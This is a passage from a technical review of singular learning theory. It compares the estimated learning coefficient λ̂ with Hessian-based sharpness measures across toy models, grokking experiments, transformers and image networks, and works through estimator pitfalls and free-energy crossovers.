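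The step size has the most influence on accuracy, according to Lau and colleagues. A quadratic bowl shows why. Write k_i = nβh_i + γ for the total restoring force in direction i. With gradients from the full data set, the SGLD update settles to a variance of

1/(k_i(1 − ηk_i/4))

instead of 1/k_i. If ηk_i is 0.4, that direction's contribution to λ̂ is 11% too high, and if ηk_i is 2, it is twice the correct value. From 4 upwards, the samples diverge. On a computer, the loss then grows until it exceeds the largest number the machine can represent.

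Steps that are too small cause the opposite error. The variance in direction i takes about 1/(ηk_i) steps to settle, so a chain that starts at w* and stops early underestimates λ. In their handwritten-digit experiment, Lau and colleagues used η = 0.00001, γ = 100 and 400 steps. On a bowl with these settings, a direction with nβh_i = γ would contribute on average only 31% of its settled value. This is consistent with their estimate rising as they lengthened the chains.

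Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the chain and discarding everything before it levels off, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. They also suggest calculating how often MALA would accept the steps, and adjusting the step size η until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. They say to increase η when acceptance is below this range, but this appears to be a slip, because low acceptance indicates numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

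A negative estimate is the clearest warning sign, since λ is always positive. It occurs when the sampler finds parameters with lower loss than w*, often because w* is not a minimum. In the quadratic formula, with 10,000 samples and γ = 100, a direction with curvature −0.05 contributes about −0.59 to λ̂. If the curvature is below −0.092, the pull toward w* is too weak to keep the samples nearby. At γ = 1, that threshold is −0.00092. Trained networks often have some negative Hessian eigenvalues, so their estimates may be too low even when they are positive, because the positive contributions of other directions can hide the negative ones.

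Researchers also apply the estimator during training, when the weights are usually not at a minimum. Furman and Lau did this with deep linear networks that started from very small weights. Such networks pass near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, and the rank of the map they compute rises from one saddle to the next. A modified version of λ̂ rose each time the loss dropped, so it detected changes in the network. But the volume definition of λ(w*) requires a minimum, so there is no exact λ to compare these values with.

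If γ is too small, the sampler can move into another region with a different loss and a different exponent, but if it is too large, the pull hides much of the loss's shape, as in the bowl with five parameters. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10, although they used 100 for the digit network. Since λ̂ also depends on nβ, estimates are comparable only when the settings match. In one language-model test, Lau and colleagues calculated β from the batch size of 100 instead of the number of samples, so the absolute value from that test is not comparable with the others.

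There is also no proof that the localized average still recovers λ(w*) when a Gaussian pull replaces the ball, though Lau and colleagues conjecture that it does. Some condition on γ or on the sampled region is necessary, because a Gaussian with fixed γ reduces the weight of distant parameters only by a factor that does not change with n. If the sampler explores the whole space, a distant minimum with a lower loss or a smaller exponent will therefore dominate the average once n is large enough. In the example of the point and the line, an estimate that started on the line would then move from ½ towards ¼. A real sampler may never reach the distant minimum, in which case the estimate stays local partly because the chain is short.

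## Where the two accounts favour different solutions

The point and the line also show how the various measures rank minima. The loss is

K = (w_1 − 1)² (w_1² + w_2²)⁴,

which is zero on the line w_1 = 1 and at the origin. Near a point (1, w_2) on the line, K is about (1 + w_2²)⁴(w_1 − 1)², so the Hessian has eigenvalues 2(1 + w_2²)⁴ and 0.

| Measure | Line, at (1, w_2) | Point, at (0, 0) | Lower at |
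|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian determinant | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Hessian trace | 2(1 + w_2²)⁴ | 0 | the point |
| Curved directions (Hessian rank) | 1 | 0 | the point |
| Directions leading out of the set of minima | 1 | 2 | the line |
| λ | ½ | ¼ | the point |

Only the count of directions leading out of the set favours the line, and Lau and colleagues built the example to show this failure. Dropping the zero eigenvalues from the determinant doesn't help either. The determinant is then 2(1 + w_2²)⁴ on the line and 1, the empty product, at the origin, but dividing the loss by 10 would reverse the order of these values near w_2 = 0.

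### How much posterior weight each minimum gets

Leave out sampling noise and use a uniform prior. Integrating exp(−nK) across the line and then along it gives

√(π/n) ∫ dw_2/(1 + w_2²)² = (π/2)√(π/n) ≈ 2.8 n^(−1/2).

Near the origin, K is about ρ⁸, where ρ is the distance from it, and the integral is

∫ exp(−nρ⁸) 2πρ dρ = (π/4) Γ(¼) n^(−1/4) ≈ 2.8 n^(−1/4).

The two constants happen to be nearly equal, so the point outweighs the whole line by a factor of about n^(1/4), which is about 3 for a hundred samples and 32 for a million.

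λ is ½ everywhere along the line, and only curvature distinguishes one point from another. The trace is 2 at (1, 0) and 32 at (1, 1), and the posterior density at (1, 1) is a quarter of the density at (1, 0).

The trace and λ agree about the line and the point, but they disagree about a simpler pair of minima. Suppose one region of parameter space has a narrow valley with loss 100a², where b can vary between −1 and 1, and another has a round bowl with loss a² + b². The trace is 200 in the valley and 4 in the bowl, so it favours the bowl. But λ is ½ in the valley and 1 in the bowl, so it favours the valley. The posterior weights are 0.35/√n for the valley and 3.14/n for the bowl, so the valley has more weight from about 80 samples onwards and eleven times as much at 10,000. Both minima are minimally singular, so half the Hessian's rank, which counts the nonzero curvatures, gives the correct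 λ. The trace ranks the minima differently because it adds up the curvatures.

### Loss against λ as data accumulate

All of this compares minima with equal loss. Lau and colleagues warn that a lower λ is evidence of more posterior weight only in that case. When the losses differ, the free energy of a region is approximately

nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and c collects the bounded terms.

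Let solution B have a lower loss than solution A but a higher λ. With few samples the λ log n term can dominate, and the posterior then favours A. Since n grows faster than log n, B eventually wins. If the constants are equal, the switch happens when

n/log n = (λ_B − λ_A)/(L_A − L_B).

The posterior switches to B when B's loss is lower by (log n)/n for each unit by which its λ is higher. This threshold is 0.046 with 100 samples and 0.0009 with 10,000, so with more data, a smaller reduction in loss is enough to offset the same increase in λ. If B's loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 10, the switch happens at about 117,000 samples.

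In Balasubramanian's phase transition, both solutions have λ = d/2, so the robust solution's advantage stays fixed as the sample size n grows. Here the simpler solution's advantage grows with log n, although the difference in loss eventually outweighs it.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for such a switch in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time, so the network can use superposition, which means representing more inputs than it has hidden units, with some interference between them.

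Each input has a column of two weights, which define an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In the 6-gon, every input has an arrow. In the 5-gon, one input has no arrow, and its output bias can take any negative value. The 5⁺-gon also has one input without an arrow, but its output bias is 1/12, so the model always outputs 1/12 for that input.

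| Solution | λ | Loss L | Prior's penalty, ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

Here λ is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. The model has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary in three directions without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

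In the paper's normalization, the 5-gon and the 6-gon have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. The last term is the difference in the prior's penalty, and without it the crossover would be at about 445 samples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, using ten data sets at each size, the 6-gon took over from the 5-gon between 600 and 700 samples.

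The agreement depends on an inconsistency in the paper, which includes a factor of ½ in front of the squared error in the likelihood but omits it from L. With that factor in L, the same equation puts the crossover at about 1,300 samples. The constant also leaves out the curvatures, and each extra nat in it would move the crossover by about 55 samples. Still, if both solutions had the same coefficient on log n, as they do under BIC, the crossover would be at 134 samples, and the curvatures would have to contribute almost ten nats to move it to 601. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the exponents differ, but it does not distinguish λ from half the Hessian's rank, because all three solutions are minimally singular after allowing for rotation.

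Chen and colleagues distinguish these Bayesian transitions, which happen as n grows, from transitions during training at a fixed n. They ran SGD on 1,000 samples, starting either near a 4-gon or from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of known solutions, and the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ rose at each step. They conjecture that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions at some sample size. Their free energy curves support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two.

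SGD did not always move to the solution that the free energy formula favours. At 1,000 samples, the formula favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon by more than a thousand to one, but SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. It did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, although the formula favours the 5-gon by about thirty to one at that sample size and favours the 5⁺-gon only above about 1,600 samples. SGD seems to have taken whatever downhill steps in the loss were available, regardless of which solution had the higher posterior probability.

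### Grokking as a change of basin

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret it as a move from a memorizing basin with higher λ to a generalizing basin with lower λ. Both basins have nearly zero training loss, so λ should determine which one is favoured.

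Their task is addition modulo a prime p. The network has 2p inputs, K hidden units that square their input, and p outputs. Early in training, they assume, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values and only the outgoing weights adapt. The model is then linear in the weights that change, and

λ = ½ p min(l, K),

where l is the dimension of the space that the hidden units' outputs can span on the data. Later the hidden weights learn too. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, and rescaling makes one direction redundant, so a typical solution that uses every unit has

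λ = ½ K(3p − 1).

The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. Random hidden units of this kind give linearly independent outputs over the 2,809 possible sums, so the first formula gives 27,136. The second gives 80,896, although λ can't exceed about 74,400 at a typical solution, because fitting 53 outputs on 2,809 sums imposes only 148,877 conditions. The formulas therefore give the generalizing solution the higher λ, the opposite of the proposed explanation. Cullen and colleagues allow that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, in which case that smaller number replaces K. The order would reverse only if the trained network used at most 343 distinct units. The formulas also describe different models, one with frozen hidden weights and one without, so they don't directly compare two basins of the same loss.

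The case for a fall in λ therefore rests on the estimates. Over 100 training runs, λ̂ rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new data climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The Hessian trace did the same until the end of grokking. After that, λ̂ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing unneeded structure while sharpening the directions that remained. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it. Rescaling changes the trace but not λ, so a shift in the relative scale of the layers' weights could account for part of the divergence.

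They also found that the final λ̂ grew linearly with p and with K. This matches the formula for feature learning, but ½pK is also linear in both, so only the slopes could distinguish the two formulas. The slopes are not usable because λ̂ for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's step size and with γ, the strength of the pull towards the solution. Comparisons within one run, at fixed settings, are more reliable. Cullen and colleagues say that their theory ranks basins and doesn't describe how SGD moves between them.

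### Shifting λ through the training data

An experiment by Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, comes closer to an intervention. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could fit it perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned. On average, networks trained on the original data got 31% of them right, and most had learned the counting rule.

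Wang and Murfet measured how extra weight on each training string would change λ̂ at each kind of solution. They then added strings that they expected to raise λ̂ at the nesting solutions. On the new data, λ̂ rose at those solutions and hardly changed at the counting ones, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. They expected a second set of strings to raise λ̂ at the counting solutions, but it fell at all the solutions, most at the nesting ones, and accuracy on the omitted strings rose to 50%.

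In both cases training moved towards the solution whose relative λ̂ had dropped, even though one intervention worked in an unintended way. Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so the training loss alone gives no reason to prefer either. But the new strings also change the gradients from the first step of training. Wang and Murfet also did not measure the Hessian trace or any other Hessian quantity, and one of these might have predicted the same shifts.

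### Noise that lowers the trace

A separate line of theory concerns the effect of gradient noise after the loss reaches zero, rather than the posterior. Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved that SGD with label noise locally lowers the Hessian trace. Damian and colleagues (2021) extended this result by showing that it reaches an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on the trace. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived the full path that SGD follows in the limit of small step sizes.

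Label noise means adding a fresh random error of size δ to the target at every step. If the network fits the data perfectly, this error is all that remains of the gradient. Under squared loss its covariance is δ²H, so the noise is strongest where the loss is most curved and absent along the surface of minima. The force pulling the parameters back to the surface is proportional to the curvature too. The curvature cancels, and with step size η the parameters fluctuate with the same variance, ηδ²/2, in every curved direction. Their average excess loss is then

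½ Σ h_i (ηδ²/2) = (ηδ²/4) tr H.

Gradient descent lowers this average by moving along the surface towards points with a smaller trace. This movement is slow, taking on the order of 1/η² steps.

Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, favours solutions with a small determinant (the product of the nonzero curvatures), whereas label noise favours a small trace. Under isotropic noise, the variance in direction i is proportional to 1/h_i, and Li and colleagues find a random walk along the surface of minima with a drift towards a smaller determinant. In the long run, the density along the surface is proportional to 1/√(h_1 … h_r), which is also the factor that appears in the evidence for a smooth surface of minima.

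It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary SGD. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that label noise brings the trace arbitrarily close to its global minimum among zero-loss solutions. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD instead minimizes the fluctuation of the gradient. In its experiments on four models, solutions became sharper as label noise became more uneven across directions. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise concludes that the preference for flat solutions depends on the model and is not universal.

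### When the endpoint also has the lowest λ

Li and colleagues assume that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank r. Every point of such a surface is minimally singular, so λ is r/2 everywhere on it, including at the endpoint of the drift. On the curve w_1w_2 = 1, for example, label noise moves the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) and lowers the trace of the Hessian from 100 to 2, while λ stays at ½.

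λ can change only where the rank drops, at the edge of the surface or where it meets another. The main application in Li and colleagues' paper ends at such an edge. The model predicts Σ z_j(u_j² − v_j²) from d inputs z_j, and the true relation uses only κ of them. With random inputs, label noise finds the true relation from a number of samples proportional to κ log d, whereas plain gradient descent from a large starting point needs on the order of d. For inputs of ±1, the trace is proportional to the sum of all the u_j² and v_j², so lowering it switches off the unneeded inputs.

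At that endpoint the Hessian's rank falls from n to κ, but λ does not fall. Near u_j = v_j = 0, the region where |u_j² − v_j²| is below t has an area of order t log(1/t), compared with order t elsewhere. The logarithm doesn't affect the exponent. If the n training inputs are linearly independent, the training loss has λ = n/2 at every solution that fits the data. The population loss has λ = d/2 at every minimum. Here the trace favours the sparse solution over the others that fit the training data, but λ does not.

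In other cases the two accounts agree. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies isotropic noise without assuming that the minima form a smooth surface, and divides them into pieces on which λ and the multiplicity m are constant. The limiting motion can pass from one piece to another only if the new piece has lower λ, or equal λ and higher m. For the loss w_1⁴w_2², λ is ½ on the w_1-axis and ¼ on the w_2-axis. Along the w_1-axis the drift is −2/w_1, which is strong enough near the origin that the parameters reach it in finite time and then stay on the w_2-axis. Label noise also moves the parameters along the w_1-axis towards the origin, where λ is lower and the trace of the Hessian is zero, but they never reach it because the drift is proportional to −w_1³ and weakens as they approach.

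Larsson derives this motion as a candidate limit but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The method covers only analytic losses and isotropic noise, and its λ is that of the training loss on a fixed data set, whereas Watanabe's is that of the population loss. There is some related evidence for ordinary gradient noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work in which this noise draws networks towards parameters where some units have vanished or become redundant, and Fukumizu's results show that such parameters are degenerate.

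The trace and λ can also pull in opposite directions on connected minima. Take three weights and the loss

(1 − c²)²a² + c⁴b².

When a = b = 0, the loss is zero for every c, and the curvatures are 2(1 − c²)² and 2c⁴. Their sum, the trace of the Hessian, is smallest at c = 0.71, where the trace and λ are both 1. At c = 0, the trace is 2 but λ is only ¾. If c starts at 0.5, label noise raises it to 0.71, away from the lower λ at c = 0. Isotropic noise tends to lower c towards 0, because the product of the curvatures is largest at 0.71.

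A further obstacle is that the minima can form separate sets. On the line w_1 = 1 in the first example, both kinds of noise pull the parameters towards (1, 0), where the trace is 2 and λ is ½. The origin has a lower trace and λ, but no path of minima connects it to the line.

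## Measurements of the learning coefficient beside Hessian measures, 2023 to 2026

The examples above in which λ and the Hessian trace disagree use losses simple enough to solve by hand. For trained networks, researchers have only estimates of both quantities. At least three studies estimated both on the same networks. Others reported only λ̂, the estimate of λ, and a large 2026 test of sharpness did not include λ̂.

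### Natural gradient descent and SGD

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so it takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect the network's output. These steps become very long in degenerate regions, so Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, expected the method to leave such regions and end at solutions with a higher λ than SGD finds. Since the Fisher matrix has no inverse at a degenerate point, they added a constant to its diagonal. A larger constant makes the method more like SGD.

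The experiments used fully connected networks of various sizes and a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Both λ̂ and the Hessian trace were higher under natural gradient descent. The difference in λ̂ held over a range of widths with both one and two hidden layers, and lowering the constant on the diagonal raised λ̂ further. The plots have error bars, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

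In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its loss and λ̂ had settled, then continued from the same weights with either SGD or natural gradient descent. λ̂ often rose under natural gradient descent, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. Increasing SGD's learning rate a hundredfold didn't raise λ̂, so longer steps alone probably don't explain the difference.

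The two measures also rose together when networks overfitted on Fashion-MNIST and validation loss, the loss on held-out images, began to climb. But in one comparison, λ̂ levelled off during training under both optimizers while the trace kept falling. Saghir and colleagues did not test which measure better predicts validation loss across networks.

Some of this agreement follows from how the estimator works. On a quadratic bowl, as shown earlier, a direction with curvature h_i contributes ½nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) to λ̂. If h_i is far above γ/(nβ), the contribution is ½ whatever the curvature. If it is far below, the contribution is approximately nβh_i/(2γ), which is proportional to the curvature. When every direction is of the second kind,

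λ̂ ≈ (nβ/(2γ)) tr H.

λ̂ counts the sharp directions and adds up the curvatures of the others. An optimizer that finds solutions with higher curvature in most directions will therefore raise both measures, even if the loss has no higher-order structure for λ̂ to detect.

### A transformer in which the measures diverge

The second comparison is in an appendix to Hoogland, Wang and colleagues' *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression, inferring a new linear function from the noisy examples in each input sequence. They computed λ̂ throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where λ̂ stopped changing.

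| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

The network first learns the best prediction that ignores the examples, then learns to use them in stage 2. In stages 3 and 4 it specializes to the kind of data it was trained on. Five runs with different random seeds went through the same five stages. The last change in λ̂ is hard to distinguish from noise because repeated estimates on the same network had an average standard deviation of 4.2.

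Hoogland and colleagues also estimated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue on batches of 1,024 samples. Both rose with λ̂ at the start of stage 2, but fell from about step 20,000 while λ̂ kept rising. All three fell early in stage 3, and the Hessian measures rose again from about step 120,000. Only one of the four stage boundaries was visible in the Hessian measures. This is limited evidence against them, because the researchers used λ̂ to define the boundaries, and two of the four are also clearly visible in the loss.

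The divergence is evidence that λ̂ and the trace measure different things, but a quadratic bowl could also produce it. In this experiment nβ was 66.7 and γ was 13.3, so the curvature that separates sharp from shallow directions is about 0.2. A quadratic bowl with 20 directions of curvature 50 and 1,000 of curvature 0.02 has a trace of 1,020 and a λ̂ of 55. If the sharp curvatures halve and the shallow ones double, the trace falls to 540 and λ̂ rises to 93. To detect degeneracy that the Hessian misses, one would have to compare λ̂ with half the effective dimensionality at the same settings, and Hoogland and colleagues did not report that comparison.

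Test loss also did not consistently follow either measure. It fell over stage 2, which ended with λ̂ rising and curvature falling, and again over stage 4, which began with λ̂ falling and curvature rising. The training data were also new at every step, so training loss and test loss hardly differed, which left little gap for either account to explain.

In the third comparison, the grokking experiment by Cullen and colleagues, λ̂ and the trace diverged only after the network had generalized. By then there was little further change in test accuracy for either measure to predict.

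### Image networks with λ̂ alone

The best-known measurements of λ̂ on a standard image network don't include a Hessian measure. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, varying one training setting at a time, with five runs for each value.

| Setting varied | Values | Training steps | Change that lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | higher |
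| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | smaller |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | higher |

Training loss reached nearly zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished the networks. Varying the learning rate and batch size gave similar results with momentum. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂. Lau and colleagues removed the runs with negative or divergent estimates, which they describe as rare.

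This is good evidence that λ̂ correlates with test accuracy across changes in how a network is trained. It doesn't favour λ̂ over sharpness, because Keskar and colleagues had already found that smaller batches lead to flatter minima and better accuracy.

The sampling runs were also short enough to make λ̂ resemble the Hessian trace. Each had at most 3,000 steps, with step size η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, so noise builds up a variance of only about 0.0006 in a shallow direction. With 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, a direction with curvature h on a quadratic bowl then contributes about 1.4h to λ̂, provided h is well below about 0.4. Only much sharper directions contribute the full ½. The ResNet18 results could therefore largely reflect a sum of curvatures. Measuring the trace on the same networks would test this.

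Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD on their MNIST network, training it 80 times with each optimizer. Entropy-SGD is meant to minimize the free energy of the region around the current weights instead of the loss at a single point. Its solutions had lower λ̂ than SGD's, and the estimates varied little between runs. Since λ̂ comes from an estimate of the same local free energy, this mainly confirms that the optimizer and the estimator work as intended. The flatness account predicts the same result, because entropy-SGD was designed to find wide valleys.

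### Language models and the search for transitions

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked λ̂ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, again with five seeds. λ̂ rose by 26.4 while the model learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which, and by another 22.5 while it learned common longer sequences. It then fell by 1.6 and rose by 8.6 as the model formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the same text. In the final stage it rose by 1.8. Separate measurements of the model's behaviour and attention patterns support this description of the stages. They did not compare λ̂ with a Hessian measure for the language model.

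Lau and colleagues trained the same architecture ten times and found that λ̂ at the end of training was stable between runs and a tiny fraction of the parameter count. That small fraction is weak evidence of degeneracy. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for the language model, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction on a quadratic bowl needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute ¼ to λ̂. A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes about 0.001, although it would add ½ to the exact λ.

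A more ambitious use of λ̂ is to predict when a network will change. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, proposed that the time a network takes to grok is exponential in the change in its free energy, estimated from the loss and λ̂, just as a chemical reaction's time is exponential in the height of its energy barrier under the Arrhenius law. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the grokking time against the free-energy change had a negative slope and a low R², so it explained little of the variation.

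Lakkapragada interprets the slope as agreeing with the hypothesis, but the paper's formula and its definition of the free-energy change have inconsistent signs, and taken literally they predict a positive slope. The Arrhenius law also concerns the barrier between two states, but this experiment measured only the states themselves. A second test, with 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, was inconclusive because the direction of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

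In the same paper, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 points between −1 and 1, with ten runs for each degree. The parameters were the polynomials' coefficients. λ̂ was well below half the number of parameters, the value for a regular model. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to this interval makes the model singular, because different coefficients might give the same function there.

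That can't be the reason, since two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The model is regular, but changing the coefficients in some combinations hardly changes the function, so the loss has very little curvature in those directions. For degree 5, with inputs spread evenly over the interval and mean squared error as the loss, the six curvatures range from about 2.3 to 0.0013. With the paper's γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, the small curvatures would lower λ̂ to about 2.1 even with perfect sampling, although λ is 3 and the model isn't degenerate.

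Lakkapragada's other results also call for caution. In linear networks with two weight matrices, the coefficients of the fitted curve were 13% to 14% below the theoretical ones. In autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, λ̂ rose linearly with the rank of the data, but Lakkapragada widened the network's narrowest layer to match the rank, so the number of parameters also rose linearly. Lakkapragada also mentions, without giving figures, that a wide ReLU network meant to memorize had a lower λ̂ than a simpler model meant to generalize. If that result is confirmed, λ̂ cannot be used to rank networks with different architectures by how well they generalize.

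An informal experiment in 2026 trained the toy model of superposition with 20 seeds in a single configuration. Only about a quarter of the runs showed a clean jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But at another setting, where no such transition happens, λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training. The experimenter concluded that λ̂ is too noisy to measure progress alone and is useful mainly to confirm other indicators. The experiment covers only one small model, but most studies of stages in training lack a control like the setting without a transition.

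### How well sharpness predicts generalization in 2026

Studies of sharpness now cover many more networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* examines 455 networks in 12 settings, with 24 to 58 networks per setting. Networks in the same setting share an architecture, data set and optimizer, but differ in learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. All have training losses of at most 0.01. The quantity to predict is the generalization gap, which is test loss minus training loss.

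The sharpness measures use the adaptive Hessian described earlier. Besides the trace, the study uses a finite-scale version, which adds random noise to the weights and averages the increase in loss. At the largest scale, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The study also measures the function norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting the average over the classes from each input's outputs.

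For each measure, the table gives the percentage of pairs of networks that it puts in the wrong order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network and data | Networks | Trace | Finite-scale trace | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 55.4 | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 34 | 63.3 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| ResNet18 without normalization, CIFAR-10 | 58 | 63.4 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| VGG13 without normalization, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 56.8 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
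| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 24 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 12.0 |
| WideResNet without normalization, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 29.1 |
| Vision transformer without normalization, CIFAR-100 | 28 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 17.2 |

The ordinary trace does worse than guessing in six of these eight settings, even though this version of it is unaffected by rescaling. The finite-scale trace does better than the ordinary trace in all eight. In most settings, the choice of scale matters much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. These results are strong evidence against curvature at a single point as an explanation of generalization, but they support a broader notion of flatness based on how the loss rises over some distance.

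Combining the finite-scale trace with the function norm gives lower error rates, such as 1.5% for the first ResNet18 setting and 2.8% for the first VGG13 setting. These percentages cover only pairs of networks in which one is lower on both measures, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. If two independent measures each misorder 20% of pairs, they misorder only about 6% of the pairs on which they agree. The improvement for ResNet18 is larger than this effect would produce. WideResNet without normalization remains largely unexplained, since even the best combination of two measures has an error rate of 27.7%.

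Some of the function norm's success may also come from using test loss rather than test accuracy. A network with larger outputs is usually more confident, so each of its mistakes adds more to the loss.

The finite-scale trace is closer to λ̂ than the Hessian is, because the trace and λ̂ both average the rise in loss over a region and so include terms beyond the second order. The finite-scale trace sets the size of that region by fixing the noise relative to the weights, whereas for λ̂ the loss and the pull toward the trained weights determine how far the samples spread. The study did not measure λ̂, so its results don't show which choice of region predicts generalization better.

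### A result that would separate the accounts

A theorem from November 2026 helps to define what such a result would look like. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss, the rank r of the Hessian satisfies

r ≤ 2λ.

The proof uses coordinates in which the excess loss near the minimum is y_1² + … + y_r² plus a function of the remaining coordinates that has no quadratic terms. The r curved directions contribute r/2 to λ, and the remaining function adds zero or more. The difference λ − r/2 is the part of λ that the Hessian rank does not capture, and it is zero at a minimally singular minimum.

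That difference is hard to measure for trained networks. Saghir and colleagues note that a trained network's Hessian almost certainly has full rank, because its smallest eigenvalues are tiny but not exactly zero. Its numerical rank therefore depends on the cutoff below which eigenvalues are treated as zero, just as λ̂ depends on γ and the chain length.

Muta and Imaizumi also use λ to bound a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every loss function near a solution to within a tolerance τ. Such numbers can limit the gap between training and test error. Their bound is

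(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants and τ must be greater than ρ. It doesn't explicitly depend on the number of parameters, and it isn't restricted to Bayesian learning. But they say that the second-order part of the loss mainly determines the covering number. The Hessian rank would then presumably give a bound at least as tight, because r is never greater than 2λ. So the theorem connects λ to generalization without showing that λ predicts it better than the rank does.

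An experiment to decide between λ̂ and the Hessian measures would need networks that have equal training loss but are ranked differently by the two, with test error that follows one of the rankings. None of the studies described here has found such networks. In the natural-gradient study the two measures mostly agreed, and in the grokking study they separated too late to decide between them. In the regression transformer they disagreed during training, but test loss fell whichever way they moved. The experiment should also compare λ̂ with half the effective dimensionality.

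The 455 networks in the sharpness study would be a good test of λ̂, because their generalization gaps are known and the ordinary trace often ranks them badly. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, training a ResNet18 and estimating λ̂ at 20 to 40 points during training took an average of 88 minutes on one graphics processor. Even if λ̂ ranked the networks correctly, something other than λ would have to explain most of the difference in their test losses if that difference were much larger than λ/n allows.

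## Exponent or total volume when data are finite, 2024 to 2026

Even an exact value of λ would not show which of two basins is larger at a given sample size, because λ leaves out the prefactor c. With n samples, the free energy contains both λ log n and a constant that includes −log c. The constant can be ignored in the limit of large n, but its size relative to λ log n shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n. Since log n is 9.2 for 10,000 samples and 18.4 for 100 million, squaring the number of samples halves the constant's relative size.

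### A shallow bowl and a narrow valley

The valley and the bowl compared earlier changed places at about 80 samples. A flatter bowl delays the switch. Let the bowl have curvature 0.01 in both directions, and let the valley have curvature 100 in one direction and none along a length of 1. Their areas are

bowl: V(ε) = 2πε/0.01 ≈ 628ε,

valley: V(ε) = 2(2ε/100)^(1/2) ≈ 0.283√ε.

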